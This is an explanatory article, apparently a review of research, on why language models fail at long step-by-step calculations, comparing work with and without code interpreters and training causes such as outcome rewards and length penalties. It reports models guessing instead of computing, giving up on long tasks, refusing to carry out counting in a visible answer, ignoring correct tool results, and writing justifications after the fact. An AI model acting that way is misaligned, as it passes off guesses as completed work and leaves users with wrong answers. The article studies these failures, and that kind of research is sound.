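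*PetriBench* reports a similar result on its most comparable task, in which a model has to follow a long sequence of firings and most failures begin with a wrong update. Its yes-or-no questions leave more room for skipping steps, because the model must decide which parts of the net to examine and when to stop. But an incomplete search isn't necessarily avoidance, since nobody could list every state of a net with hundreds of transitions by hand. The practical method is to find a rule that holds for every state, and a model that fails to find one hasn't abandoned a correct method.

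Other experiments suggest that models often fail because they lose track of the procedure, not because they get the arithmetic wrong. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had models compute MD5, a hash function that repeatedly updates four numbers, through a long series of tool calls. One component carried the four numbers from step to step and another did the arithmetic. Most failed runs failed because the model put the numbers in the wrong order or dropped or repeated a step, while arithmetic errors were rare. The model seems more likely to have dropped steps because it lost its place than to save work, since it also repeated some.

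*Debugging code world models* (2026) found something similar in a model trained to write out a program's full state after every command. When it had to follow a long series of swaps, it typically failed by writing the wrong swap, which made all later states wrong. When given the correct commands, it tracked the state correctly for hundreds of steps. But writing out every state uses many tokens, and the model used up its token budget on long program runs.

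Guessing may be more common with code from real software projects. In *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026), models often identified the path a program would take but miscalculated its state. They averaged 25% on questions about the state in a single test. According to the study, their answers occasionally described what the code seemed meant to do instead of what it did.

All of these counts come from wrong answers, so they probably miss some cases where a model skipped the work. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models* addresses this by checking whether the predicted values along a run fit together, which can expose a correct output reached by a shortcut. The problem is worse for *PetriBench*'s yes-or-no questions, because a model that skips the work and guesses will be right about half the time, and the traces of its correct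 guesses never enter the sample.

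## Solving the same problems with a code interpreter

In most of the experiments so far, models could not run code, so a wrong answer could mean that the model lacked a method or that it made a mistake while working by hand. Giving models the same problems with and without an interpreter helps separate the two. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *MathConstraint* with twelve models and 329 problems. For the six proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, average accuracy rose from 44% to 72% when they could run Python.

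### Search problems with and without Python

Solving each problem means deciding whether an object that meets certain conditions exists and, if so, giving an example. One of the 39 problem types is the Golomb ruler, on which no two pairs of marks are the same distance apart. A ruler of length 6 can have four marks, at 0, 1, 4 and 6, because the distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Four marks don't fit on a ruler of length 5, because the six distances between them would have to be different whole numbers from 1 to 5.

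The benchmark's problems are harder than this, and 101 of them have no solution. Pati and colleagues used solvers, programs that search for values meeting all the conditions, to find the right answers and to check the models' examples.

In one run, the model could only write its answer. In the other, it could also call Python up to eight times, with solver libraries installed, but the prompt made using Python optional.

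| Model | Without Python (%) | With Python (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | +34.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | +21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 | +52.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 47.4 | 66.3 | +18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9 | 62.3 | +37.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9 | 59.9 | +24.0 |
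| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.0 | 36.5 | +2.5 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 39.5 | 36.5 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5 | 31.9 | +23.4 |

Tools raised the accuracy of frontier models from 44% to 72%, an increase of about two thirds, although Pati and colleagues describe it as roughly double. Average accuracy across all twelve models rose by 20 percentage points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, partly because the researchers ran it without extended reasoning. Its score of 18.5% is below the 30.7% a model would get by always answering that no solution exists. The published percentages imply that it correctly said a solution existed for 220 of the 228 solvable problems but gave a valid example for only 44. It also recognised only 17 of the 101 impossible problems. The invalid examples could be slips or guesses, and the scores don't show which. Because Python replaced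 reasoning that was switched off for Sonnet, GPT-5.5's 14-point gain is probably a better guide to what Python adds to a strong reasoning model.

Three models gained almost nothing or got worse with a code interpreter. DeepSeek V4 Flash ended 180 of its 329 runs without formally submitting an answer, and its closing text contained a correct answer in only 19 of those runs. On an easier set of 266 problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82.7% without Python and 71.8% with it.

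Successful runs often needed several programs. When Pati and colleagues cut off the recorded runs after four rounds of calls instead of eight, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. The models weren't told about either limit and might have planned better if they had been. The choice of program also mattered because each call could run for at most 60 seconds. The two Claude models mostly wrote loops that try one candidate after another, although a solver was available.

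### What a program saves

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) explains the advantage of code by counting tokens. A loop that checks every number up to N takes a few dozen tokens to write, whether N is ten or ten million. Doing the same checks in text takes about a line per number, so the token count grows in proportion to N. Beyond some problem size, the written calculation therefore no longer fits in a given token budget, but the program still does.

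They also prove a result that does not depend on the budget. Suppose the answer includes m random bits that only a black box can supply. A model that can query the box gets them all, but a model without access has to guess, and its chance of guessing every bit correctly is 2^−m, or about one in a million for 20 bits. The proof needs an ideal black box, so it does not apply to counting, adding and elimination, which have known steps that a model can carry out in text. Success on those tasks depends on the budget and the error rate.

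The token count for a program can be misleading because it leaves out the data. Lin and Xu's example for a system of equations is a single library call, which takes a few tokens if the matrix is already in memory. With a nine-row matrix from *OMEGA* in the prompt, the model would have to copy 81 numbers into the program instead of calculating up to 204. Copying is still much easier, but the amount to copy grows with the matrix.

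Long answers limit the saving in the same way. A few lines of code generate the 1,023 moves for ten disks, but if the answer has to include the list, the model must still copy out every move. Code therefore saves the most when the data are in a file and the answer is short.

### A correct program that the model cannot run

An interpreter does more than calculate. It encourages the model to state its method precisely, and it returns results that the model can use to revise its work. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested which of these accounts for the improvement. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning problems unlike those in the training data.)

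The task is to work out a hidden rule one term at a time. Each example is a row of 0s and 1s, containing switches and twelve data digits, with an output of 0 or 1. Each term of the rule uses its own switch and three of the data digits, and equals 1 only if all four are 1. The output is 1 when an odd number of terms equal 1. The model gets the first g terms and 32 rows, and has to name the three data digits in the next term. There are 220 choices, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

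In every row, the next term's switch is on and all later switches are off. The model can therefore work out the known terms, compare them with the output, and deduce the value of the next term. Here is a small version with six data digits, in which term 1 uses digits 1, 2 and 3, and term 2 uses digits 2, 4 and 5:

| Row | Switches 1 and 2 | Data digits | Term 1 | Term 2 | Output | Next term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
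| A | 1, 1 | 1 1 1 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1 | 0 1 0 1 1 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both rows, one known term equals 1 but the output is 0, so the next term must also equal 1. That term's three digits must therefore all be 1 in both rows, and only digits 2, 5 and 6 are.

The method stays the same as g increases, but the model has to evaluate more terms, about 16g, because about half of the known switches are on in each row. The table shows the results for two 2026 models at high reasoning effort.

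| Known terms, g | Terms to evaluate | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 240 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 2,032 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 4,080 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended four more of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts with code at the largest size.

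Rare errors in individual evaluations could account for the collapse in accuracy without tools. If the models got 0.17% of the evaluations wrong and every error spoiled the answer, the compounding formula would give accuracies of 66%, 3% and 0.1%, compared with the 80%, 3% and 0.5% that the two models together scored. The comparison is rough because not every error would spoil the answer, and the models may also have given up on some of the larger problems.

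The test without execution used two small reasoning models, the 4-billion and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. Each model first solved a step with 31 known terms by writing and running code. The researchers then left the program and its output in the conversation, told the model it could no longer run code, and gave it new rows for the next step. The model could revise its prediction up to three times.

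Over 500 trials, the smaller model started at 0.2% and fell to 0%, while the larger one stayed at 0.4%. Both results are close to chance. A correct program and several chances to reconsider did not help the models without a computer to run the program. Models also failed in the Tower of Hanoi experiment when they were given the algorithm, but here the model had just used the method successfully, so it clearly had a working version of it.

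The test would be more informative on shorter problems, because both models already scored close to chance at this size without tools, and their scores could hardly fall further. With three or seven known terms, a model can still do some of the work by hand, and a correct program might help it avoid mistakes.

Code did not always save tokens. On problems with 31 known terms, token use with and without tools differed by at most about 35%, and the larger Qwen3 models often used fewer tokens with tools. The main benefit of tools on these problems was accuracy. On problems with 127 known terms, the smaller model also had to run and correct its code several times, while one program was often enough for the larger model.

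### Questions about tables

Tables are a practical case because the data are often already in a file, so the model doesn't have to copy them. *TReB* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 7,790 questions, most of them about tables, and compares three ways of answering them. The tables average 64 rows and 8 columns.

| Mode | What the model receives | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
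| Text reasoning | The whole table as text | Works through the table in writing |
| One program | Basic information about the columns | Writes a program whose output becomes the answer |
| Repeated programs | The location of the file | Alternates between reasoning and code, and sees each result |

Suppose a user asks how many of 64 orders came from Spain, and the file says "Spain" in nine rows and "ES" in three. A model that reads the table as text can recognise both spellings, but it has to keep count through all the rows. A single program that searches for "Spain" counts accurately but returns 9 because it misses the three "ES" rows. If the model can run several programs, it can first print every country name in the column, notice "ES", and then count both spellings to get 12.

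The modes give the model different information as well as different ways to calculate, so a gap between their scores would not measure the benefit of code alone. For example, a model that writes one program is never shown any odd spellings. *TReB* also uses a language model to score each answer from 0 to 10, with partial credit for incomplete lists, so its scores are not the percentage of answers that are exactly right.

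Text reasoning does better than code on some tables. *ASTRA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tables with merged cells and several layers of headers. In one example, a column labeled "Percent" can't be understood without the region named above it. A program that selects "Percent" could easily get the wrong column.

A language model first rebuilds the table as a tree, with each value below all the headers that apply to it. The model then answers the question twice, once by searching the tree in text and once by writing code. On SSTQA, a set of semi-structured tables, it got 79.8% of answers right with text and 75.3% with code. The same model, DeepSeek-V3, got 63.2% when it read the original table as plain text, so rebuilding the table probably helped more than the choice between text and code. As in *TReB*, the model had less information when it wrote code, because it received the tree's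 structure without most of the values.

### Missing and unnecessary tool calls

A model may rarely use a code interpreter because it doesn't need one, so a low rate of tool use does not prove that it prefers to work by hand. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 competition problems that a judge model had rated as ones where Python would help but would not be enough to solve them. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. Some of the problems on which GPT-5 ran no code may have needed only a few lines of arithmetic.

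Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, come closer to measuring whether a model needs tools. They had each model try each question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, eight times without tools. They counted a question as easy for a model if it answered correctly in at least half of its attempts, and as hard otherwise. They then offered the model tools and let it decide whether to use them. The table shows six of the sixteen models.

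| Model | Calls per easy question | Calls per hard question | Easy questions correct, without and with tools (%) | Hard questions correct, without and with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99.3, 95.0 | 11.2, 17.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 95.2, 90.2 | 26.1, 54.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.88 | 98.0, 86.5 | 11.9, 62.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 96.4, 79.7 | 16.9, 52.8 |
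| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 | 0.92 | 99.2, 97.6 | 8.1, 10.3 |
| ReTool-32B | 3.09 | 2.90 | 98.1, 91.8 | 13.0, 12.2 |

Most of these models used tools about as often on questions they could already solve as on questions they usually got wrong. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.20 calls per attempt at hard questions, so it made no call in at least 80% of those attempts, although it got only 17% of them right. This is a fairly clear case of underuse. ReTool-32B, a model trained to use code, made about three calls even on easy questions.

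Zeng and colleagues conclude that tools lower accuracy on easy questions by an average of 3 to 14 points, depending on the group of models. The real loss is probably smaller. GLM-4.6's accuracy on hard questions rose by 28 points with tools, but it made no tool calls in at least 90% of its attempts at them, so the calls can account for at most 10 of those points. Some of the rest is probably luck. A question on which eight attempts happened to go badly will look easier the next time, and one on which they happened to go well will look harder. The 14-point loss is also an average for six open models, and it comes mostly from two small Llama models. The other four, all Qwen models, lost only 2.5 points on average.

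A second experiment depends less on luck because it used 1,024 attempts per question to measure what a model could do without tools. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on questions that it got right more than 90% of the time. On questions that it got right less than 20% of the time, it often made no call at all, and neither did Gemini 3. (The figure of 2.2 is hard to square with the 0.56 calls that Qwen3-8B made on easy questions in the first experiment, even though the second one also included competition problems.)

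Models also call tools that cannot help. On a test where every available tool was irrelevant to the request, the leading models made no tool call 80.2% of the time and open models 62.5%.

These results count against a general preference for manual computation, because models also run programs for arithmetic they can do reliably by hand. They seem to be poor at judging when they need help, so the same model can call the interpreter unnecessarily on one question and fail to call it on another where it would be useful.

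### Checking an answer and ignoring the check

Some models work out the answer in text and then run a program to confirm it. *Beyond Accuracy* calls this "confirmatory tool usage" in its analysis of tool costs. In most of the models it examined there, the longest stretch of reasoning came before the first tool call.

A late call costs more than the extra reasoning suggests, because the server may have to process all the earlier text again after each call. *Beyond Accuracy* estimates the total cost as

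Σ (Pᵢ + γ × Lᵢ × Dᵢ)

where Pᵢ is the number of tokens the server processes at the start of turn i, Lᵢ is the length of the text at that point, Dᵢ is the number of tokens the model then writes, and γ is a constant that depends on the model and the hardware. For Qwen3-32B, γ is 0.002. The unit is the cost of processing one input token.

With a 500-token prompt, a 100-token program, a 20-token output and a 200-token final answer, the final turn comes to 620 + 0.002 × 620 × 200 = 868 units if the model writes the program straight away. If the model first uses 5,000 tokens on a hand calculation, the same turn comes to 5,620 + 0.002 × 5,620 × 200 = 7,868 units, about nine times as much.

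A check can still be worthwhile if the model corrects its answer when the program's output contradicts it, but models often don't. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, had a language model examine more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use code. In 40 to 60% of the wrong solutions, the solving model's reasoning contradicted a tool result. In over half of these conflicts, the solving model kept to its own reasoning.

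Ignoring the tool's answer is sometimes sensible, because the program may be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore counted the cases where the tool had the right answer and the model ignored it. These cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every combination of the four models and four problem sets tested.

In one example, the model had to find the smallest distance a between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and give a². The squared distance is x² + (x²/2 − 9)². With u = x², this becomes u²/4 − 8u + 81, which has a minimum of 17 at u = 16. The program returned 17, but the model had reasoned that the answer was 18 and gave that instead. The squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis is 18, so the model may have assumed that these were the closest.

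### When a program takes the place of an argument

Running code removes manual arithmetic errors, but it also makes it easier to test cases instead of proving a claim. One example is the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. A program that tests n = 0 to 39 finds a prime every time. A model that stops there might conclude that the claim is true, but at n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

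Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this kind of failure tool-induced myopia. The model writes a correct program, gets a correct result, and uses it in place of reasoning that the problem still needs. This resembles complexity avoidance, but the model skips an argument instead of a long calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also skipped the argument, without using code, when it tested only one pair of numbers on a Putnam problem.

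Access to Python raised the models' average share of correct final answers from 37.8% to 43.3%. o4-mini improved the most, from 45.1% to 64.4%. The researchers also had GPT-5 rate the reasoning behind correct answers for four types of error. With Python, arithmetic and algebra errors became less common, but errors of logic, unjustified assumptions and unsuitable strategies became more common in nearly all the models, and fewer solutions were free of errors.

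This analysis covers only correct answers, so it leaves out arithmetic errors that led to wrong answers and probably understates how much Python helps with calculation. Models with Python also solved more problems. If the additional problems were harder, weaker arguments on them could explain part of the rise in logical errors.

The overall loss in quality was small and uneven. When GPT-5 compared two solutions by the same model, one with Python and one without, it chose the one without Python 52.4% of the time on average. It chose the Python version more often for two of the seven models, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. For Claude Opus 4, which ran code on almost every problem, it did so 58.6% of the time. Solutions with Python also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solution (48.8% compared with 46.2%), though a solution that takes a different valid route can also omit those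 steps.

For most models, solutions with many tool calls fared worse in these comparisons. This could mean that heavy use of code weakens reasoning, or that models make more calls when they struggle to find an argument.

The researchers also read 70 solutions themselves, the ten most suspicious correct ones from each model, and found the failure in 54.3% of them. Because of how the solutions were selected, this figure does not estimate how often the failure happens overall. Some of these solutions contained phrases such as "one numerically finds", but GPT-5 tended to use program results without saying so.

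### Prompts, training and routing

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues added one sentence to GPT-4.1's prompt, telling it to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The reasoning improved, in that a GPT-5 judge preferred the new solutions to those of the ordinary Python version 52.7% of the time. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% that GPT-4.1 got without any tools. Discouraging reliance on code seems to remove much of its benefit.

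Another experiment used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. Both answers reached the same result, but one gave the full argument and the other relied on code. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's solutions 58.2% of the time. Accuracy was 27.6%, which is 0.6 points higher than the ordinary Python version, or only six more problems out of 1,000. However, a separate model that scores individual steps gave the trained version 83.3%, compared with 85.9% for the untrained one.

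Zeng and colleagues used the same training method to reduce unnecessary calls. They paired correct answers that used few calls with answers that used too many. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut tool use by 82.8%, and accuracy rose by 3%. When they tried reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the number of tool calls grew during training. Adding a reward for efficiency cut calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy.

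Other training methods encourage models to use code more often or earlier. Lin and Xu found that a simple bonus for early tool use can make training unstable, so they instead adjusted a score calculated later, which measures how much better an answer is than others to the same problem. Their model ran code sooner and more often without losing accuracy. This could reduce long hand calculations that a program then repeats, but it could also add unnecessary calls on easy problems.

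Training can also target how a model uses the interpreter. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) added training examples of checking intermediate results, backing out of failed attempts and working backwards from the goal. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.3% from training on worked examples and 10.7% from reinforcement learning. Two of the three models tested improved, but the third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than with ordinary training.

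Xu and colleagues address the problem of models ignoring the interpreter's results with a method that requires no training. It measures how confident the model was when it wrote the program. The method takes the probability of the most likely choice for each token and computes the geometric mean of these probabilities, which a few uncertain tokens pull down. A program of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60 would score (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60)^(1/3), or about 0.84. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system inserts a message telling the model to trust the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to rethink its reasoning and its code.

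This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points in eight open models, and token use fell by 5 to 11% in the four for which Xu and colleagues report it. Much of the improvement in the 7-billion-parameter models came from Minerva, one of the five sets of problems. SimpleTIR-7B's accuracy rose from 30.1% to 46.7% on Minerva, but only from 82.1% to 83.2% on MATH-500. The method also assumes that code the model writes with confidence is usually correct, so it would do little about a program that counts only the rows labelled "Spain" if the model wrote it confidently.

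Guo and colleagues' system answers each question both in text and with code. If the two answers differ, a small model compares them with the original table and picks the more plausible one. The system has to do the work twice, but it doesn't have to predict which method will suit the question. The small model reads the table as text, so it could make the counting errors that the code was supposed to prevent.

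## What the cases share and how the explanations compare

In nearly all of these experiments, the models already had a working method or were given one in the prompt, and the difficulty was the number of steps. The calculations failed when the model got a single step wrong, lost track of the state (its place in a string, or the counters in a net), or stopped working through the steps.

### Where the calculations failed

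| Task | Code available? | Method known? | What failed first | How researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and multiplying long numbers | No | Yes | A step, often a carry | Analysis of wrong answers |
| Counting identical letters | No | Yes | Mostly the state or a step; the will to continue in about 23% of wrong traces | Labels on 697 wrong traces |
| Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s | None mentioned | Yes, in some prompts | The will to continue | Refusals and short visible answers |
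| Matrix rank | None mentioned | Probably | A step or the will; unresolved | Share of conjecture in wrong traces |
| Sums of squares | None mentioned | Yes, in the prompt | The will, at the last step | Reading of responses |
| Logic formulas and travel plans | None mentioned | Probably | A step for o1, the will for some ordinary models | Selected examples |
| Tower of Hanoi | No | Yes | The will for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a step for most others | A simulator, and labels on remarks about length |
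| Petri nets | No | The rules, but not always a way to search | A step or the state on long sequences | Labels on the first error in 2,960 traces |
| Program runs | No | Yes, the program | A step | Hand labels on 1,400 failures |
| Finding a hidden rule | Removed after one use | Yes, the model had written a program | Probably a step | Runs with and without code |
| Competition mathematics with an interpreter | Yes | Varies | Use of the tool's result | Comparison of tool results with the model's reasoning |

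The evidence for slips is better than the evidence for avoidance. Anyone can check a carry or a move against the correct one, but the claim that a model stopped doing the work usually depends on what the model wrote about the task or on how another model labeled its output.

The labels also differ between studies. *AlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of algorithm problems, has one label for refusing to carry out the steps ("Execution Unwillingness") and another for a baseless answer ("Random Guess"). Both fit the definition of complexity avoidance. A third label covers answers that replace the requested algorithm with a formula, which could be a good shortcut.

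The word "lazy" is especially confusing because two of the studies use it in nearly opposite senses. In the sums-of-squares study, it meant skipping the matrix step. In *D-CORE*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use "lazy reasoning" for long traces that keep revising earlier thoughts but rarely break the task into parts. They found it in Qwen3-8B on tasks that need several rounds of tool calls. A model that reasons this way writes too much, so their results are not evidence that models skip work.

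### Rewards for a lucky guess

An outcome reward pays as much for a lucky guess as for a full calculation. If a guess is right with probability g, the compounding formula implies that guessing earns more on average once

(1 − e)^n < g

With an error rate of 0.001 per step, the chance of getting every step right falls to the chance of guessing correctly after about 693 steps on a yes-or-no question and about 1,386 steps on a question with four options. The explanation therefore predicts that models will guess on long problems with few plausible answers.

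The sums-of-squares problems fit, since the answer is yes or no and the last step is very long. So do the Petri net questions on which some models seem to have given the same answer every time. Matrix rank fits if the model makes enough errors. With a 1% error rate per entry, a model would get all 204 entries of a nine-row elimination right only 13% of the time, and guessing "one less than full rank" could easily be right more often.

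An outcome reward doesn't explain the Tower of Hanoi case. It neither encourages nor discourages inventing a list of 511 moves, because such a list has practically no chance of being right and every wrong answer earns zero.

There is little direct evidence from training. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) sorted solutions by whether the answer was right and whether the steps were valid, then compared their rewards. Lucky guesses earned about as much as sound solutions, and nearly correct solutions earned about as little as thoroughly bad ones. This is true by definition for an outcome reward, but the study found the same tendency in two reward models built to judge individual steps, which is more surprising.

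*The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues from theory that a model rewarded this way may learn to guess first and then write a plausible justification. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) proposes much the same cause for shortcuts on science benchmarks, but calls it a conjecture and suggests a controlled training experiment as the next step.

If outcome rewards teach guessing, reasoning models should guess more than ordinary ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough test. It uses 15,282 traces from 15 open models with three to nine billion parameters, and GPT-4o labeled each trace. A "shortcut" skips necessary steps, a "lucky guess" is a right answer with wrong reasoning, and "post-hoc" reasoning works backwards from the answer. Each cell gives the percentage for reasoning models, then for ordinary ones.

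| Benchmark | Shortcut | Lucky guess | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 20.3, 34.2 | 4.4, 11.8 | 33.1, 34.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 16.4, 19.0 | 7.9, 3.6 | 22.9, 14.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 18.2, 18.3 | 6.6, 2.7 | 40.0, 23.2 |

Reasoning models took no more shortcuts than ordinary models, and Arcuschin and colleagues found that they took fewer on Putnam problems. Both results count against the explanation in *The Policy Cliff*. But on two of the three benchmarks, reasoning models made more lucky guesses and justified more answers after the fact, as the paper predicts. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the models also differ in other parts of their training and longer traces contain more for the judge to flag.

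Imitation can also change a model's habits before any outcome reward. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo-3 that had learned from examples but not yet from reinforcement learning. The reasoning version corrected itself in 34.5% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the ordinary version. They don't report shortcut rates for this pair.

### Pressure to be brief

A length penalty can give guessing a higher average reward than careful work, even when careful work would usually succeed. In a common form described by *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), a correct answer of L tokens receives a reward of 1 − γL and a wrong answer receives nothing. Suppose γ is 0.00005, a fairly heavy penalty. A calculation that takes 10,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time then has an average reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, while a 200-token guess that is right half the time averages 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.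 If the calculation took only 1,000 tokens, it would average 0.855, well above the guess.

A token limit during training works in a similar way. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes ThinkPrune, a method that cuts off responses at a maximum length. A response without an answer earns no reward, so the model learns to write less. The developers then lower the limit in stages.

Such training does shorten traces, even on problems harder than those in the training set. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K with a length penalty. Those word problems are so easy for the model that it could cut its reasoning by 90% and still answer correctly. Its traces also became much shorter on competition mathematics, where it needed the reasoning more.

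Shorter traces don't necessarily mean that the model skipped work, though. According to *Learning When to Stop*, ThinkPrune had little effect on performance. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* trained Qwen3-4B to use about 2,000 tokens per problem and kept its average accuracy within 1.4 points of the original model's, which had an 8,000-token limit. Cutting off the original model at 2,048 tokens lowered its accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%. The trained model had apparently learned to leave out text it didn't need.

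Stronger pressure can remove the reasoning altogether. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that suggests search queries, found that a fixed length penalty first produced direct answers with little visible reasoning. With further training, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model learned to keep its suggestions tied to the user's input. The report also notes that a response may be short because the request was easy or because the model guessed, which applies to every case here.

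This explanation predicts that models will stop far below their limit and sometimes complain about length, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did on the Tower of Hanoi. If training penalised only the length of visible text, it could also explain why GPT-5.2 refused to count digits in its visible answer even though it apparently counted them in its hidden reasoning. That is speculation, since OpenAI has not published the relevant details.

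Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine, for its essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, that Apple's results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have it. The essay doesn't describe the quirk or include test results. His claim is plausible for o3-mini, whose reasoning shrank the most in the Apple study, but he is not in a position to know how Anthropic and DeepSeek trained the two models that gave up most often.

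The counting results fit poorly with a general tendency to stop early, because in 140 of the 697 wrong traces the model repeated its checks until it ran out of tokens. The arithmetic traces were also far longer than the calculations required.

### Shortcuts learned on small problems

A quick look is often enough to solve a small problem. A model that learns this during training might take the same quick look at a large problem and miss most of what matters. This explanation predicts that the model will do roughly the same amount of work as problems grow, and that its answers to large problems will sometimes follow the pattern of smaller problems.

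Several cases involve an approach that suits simpler problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the negation of a long formula from its overall structure, a method that works for short formulas. On the Tower of Hanoi, Qwen3-4B declared a seven-disk puzzle solved at move 63, where a six-disk solution ends. In the sums-of-squares tests, a few trial points and a quick look at the coefficients settle many simple polynomials but not the complicated ones.

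Training experiments mostly count against the idea that models mainly learn shortcuts that work only on small problems. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models on 802 small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except plain imitation of examples improved accuracy on the larger problems, and reinforcement learning helped most. However, the gains almost vanished, or turned into losses, when the same procedure appeared in a different form. So the models had learned something that carries over to larger problems in the same form, but not the algorithm in general.

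The gains from training in *OMEGA* faded at higher levels. Carried-over shortcuts would produce this pattern, but so would compounding errors. The paper's results on patterned matrices count against the shortcut explanation, because training apparently made the model overlook a valid shortcut there.

A shortcut carried over from three disks does not explain the behavior of the models that gave up on the Tower of Hanoi. Their outputs named the right algorithm and described the list of moves as too long. Such a shortcut would not account for the mention of length.

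### Misjudged length

Models may stop because they expect to reach a length limit, as Lawsen suggests in the corrected *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), but he doesn't measure what limit they perceived.

Models do have some internal information about length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear formula can estimate how many tokens a model will still write from its internal state partway through a response. This estimate is of the length the model will produce, but what matters here is the length the problem requires. If a model is about to abandon a list after ten moves, the formula could estimate that stopping point very accurately even though the full solution is longer.

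If misjudgement were the main cause, models that stop early would greatly overestimate the solution's length or underestimate their limit. The 24% overestimate that Igbinedion and colleagues measured is too small to fit the first prediction. Their training made models give up less often, but it may have changed a habit without improving the models' estimates. Nobody seems to have tested whether telling a model its exact limit stops it from giving up early.

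In *TopoBench* (2026), which tests models on topological puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 gave up late in its traces. A language model labelled 900 of these traces and found that 464, or 78% of the failures, ended with DeepSeek explicitly giving up.

| Outcome | Traces | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 308 | 21,801 |
| Other failure | 128 | 34,632 |
| Surrender | 464 | 42,425 |

DeepSeek V3.2 never surrendered before 22,305 tokens. The researchers interpret this as the model reaching its limit after its reasoning had already deteriorated. They add that harder puzzles produce both longer traces and more surrenders, so length may not be the cause. Either way, the size of the task did not deter DeepSeek V3.2 at the start, whereas it did deter Claude 3.7 Sonnet with nine disks. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these two behaviours, which probably have different causes.

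### The laws of reasoning

All four explanations assume that a model sometimes puts in less effort than a problem needs. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* tries to define how much it needs. Its *compute law* says that an ideal model's effort is proportional to the work required:

C(x) ≈ α × κ(x)

Here C(x) is the average number of reasoning tokens the model writes for question x, κ(x) is the smallest number of elementary steps that solves it, and α is a constant for that model. The *accuracy law* says that accuracy falls exponentially with the same number of steps:

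A(x) = exp(−λ × κ(x))

This is the compounding formula in another notation, with λ = −ln(1 − e), so it makes the same assumptions. The sudden drops in accuracy on counting and multiplication are steeper than exponential, which contradicts the formula for current models.

Calculating κ is usually impossible because it requires proving that no shorter solution exists. The researchers therefore test two consequences: effort should not fall when a question gets harder, and the effort for two unrelated questions asked together should equal the sum of the effort for each alone.

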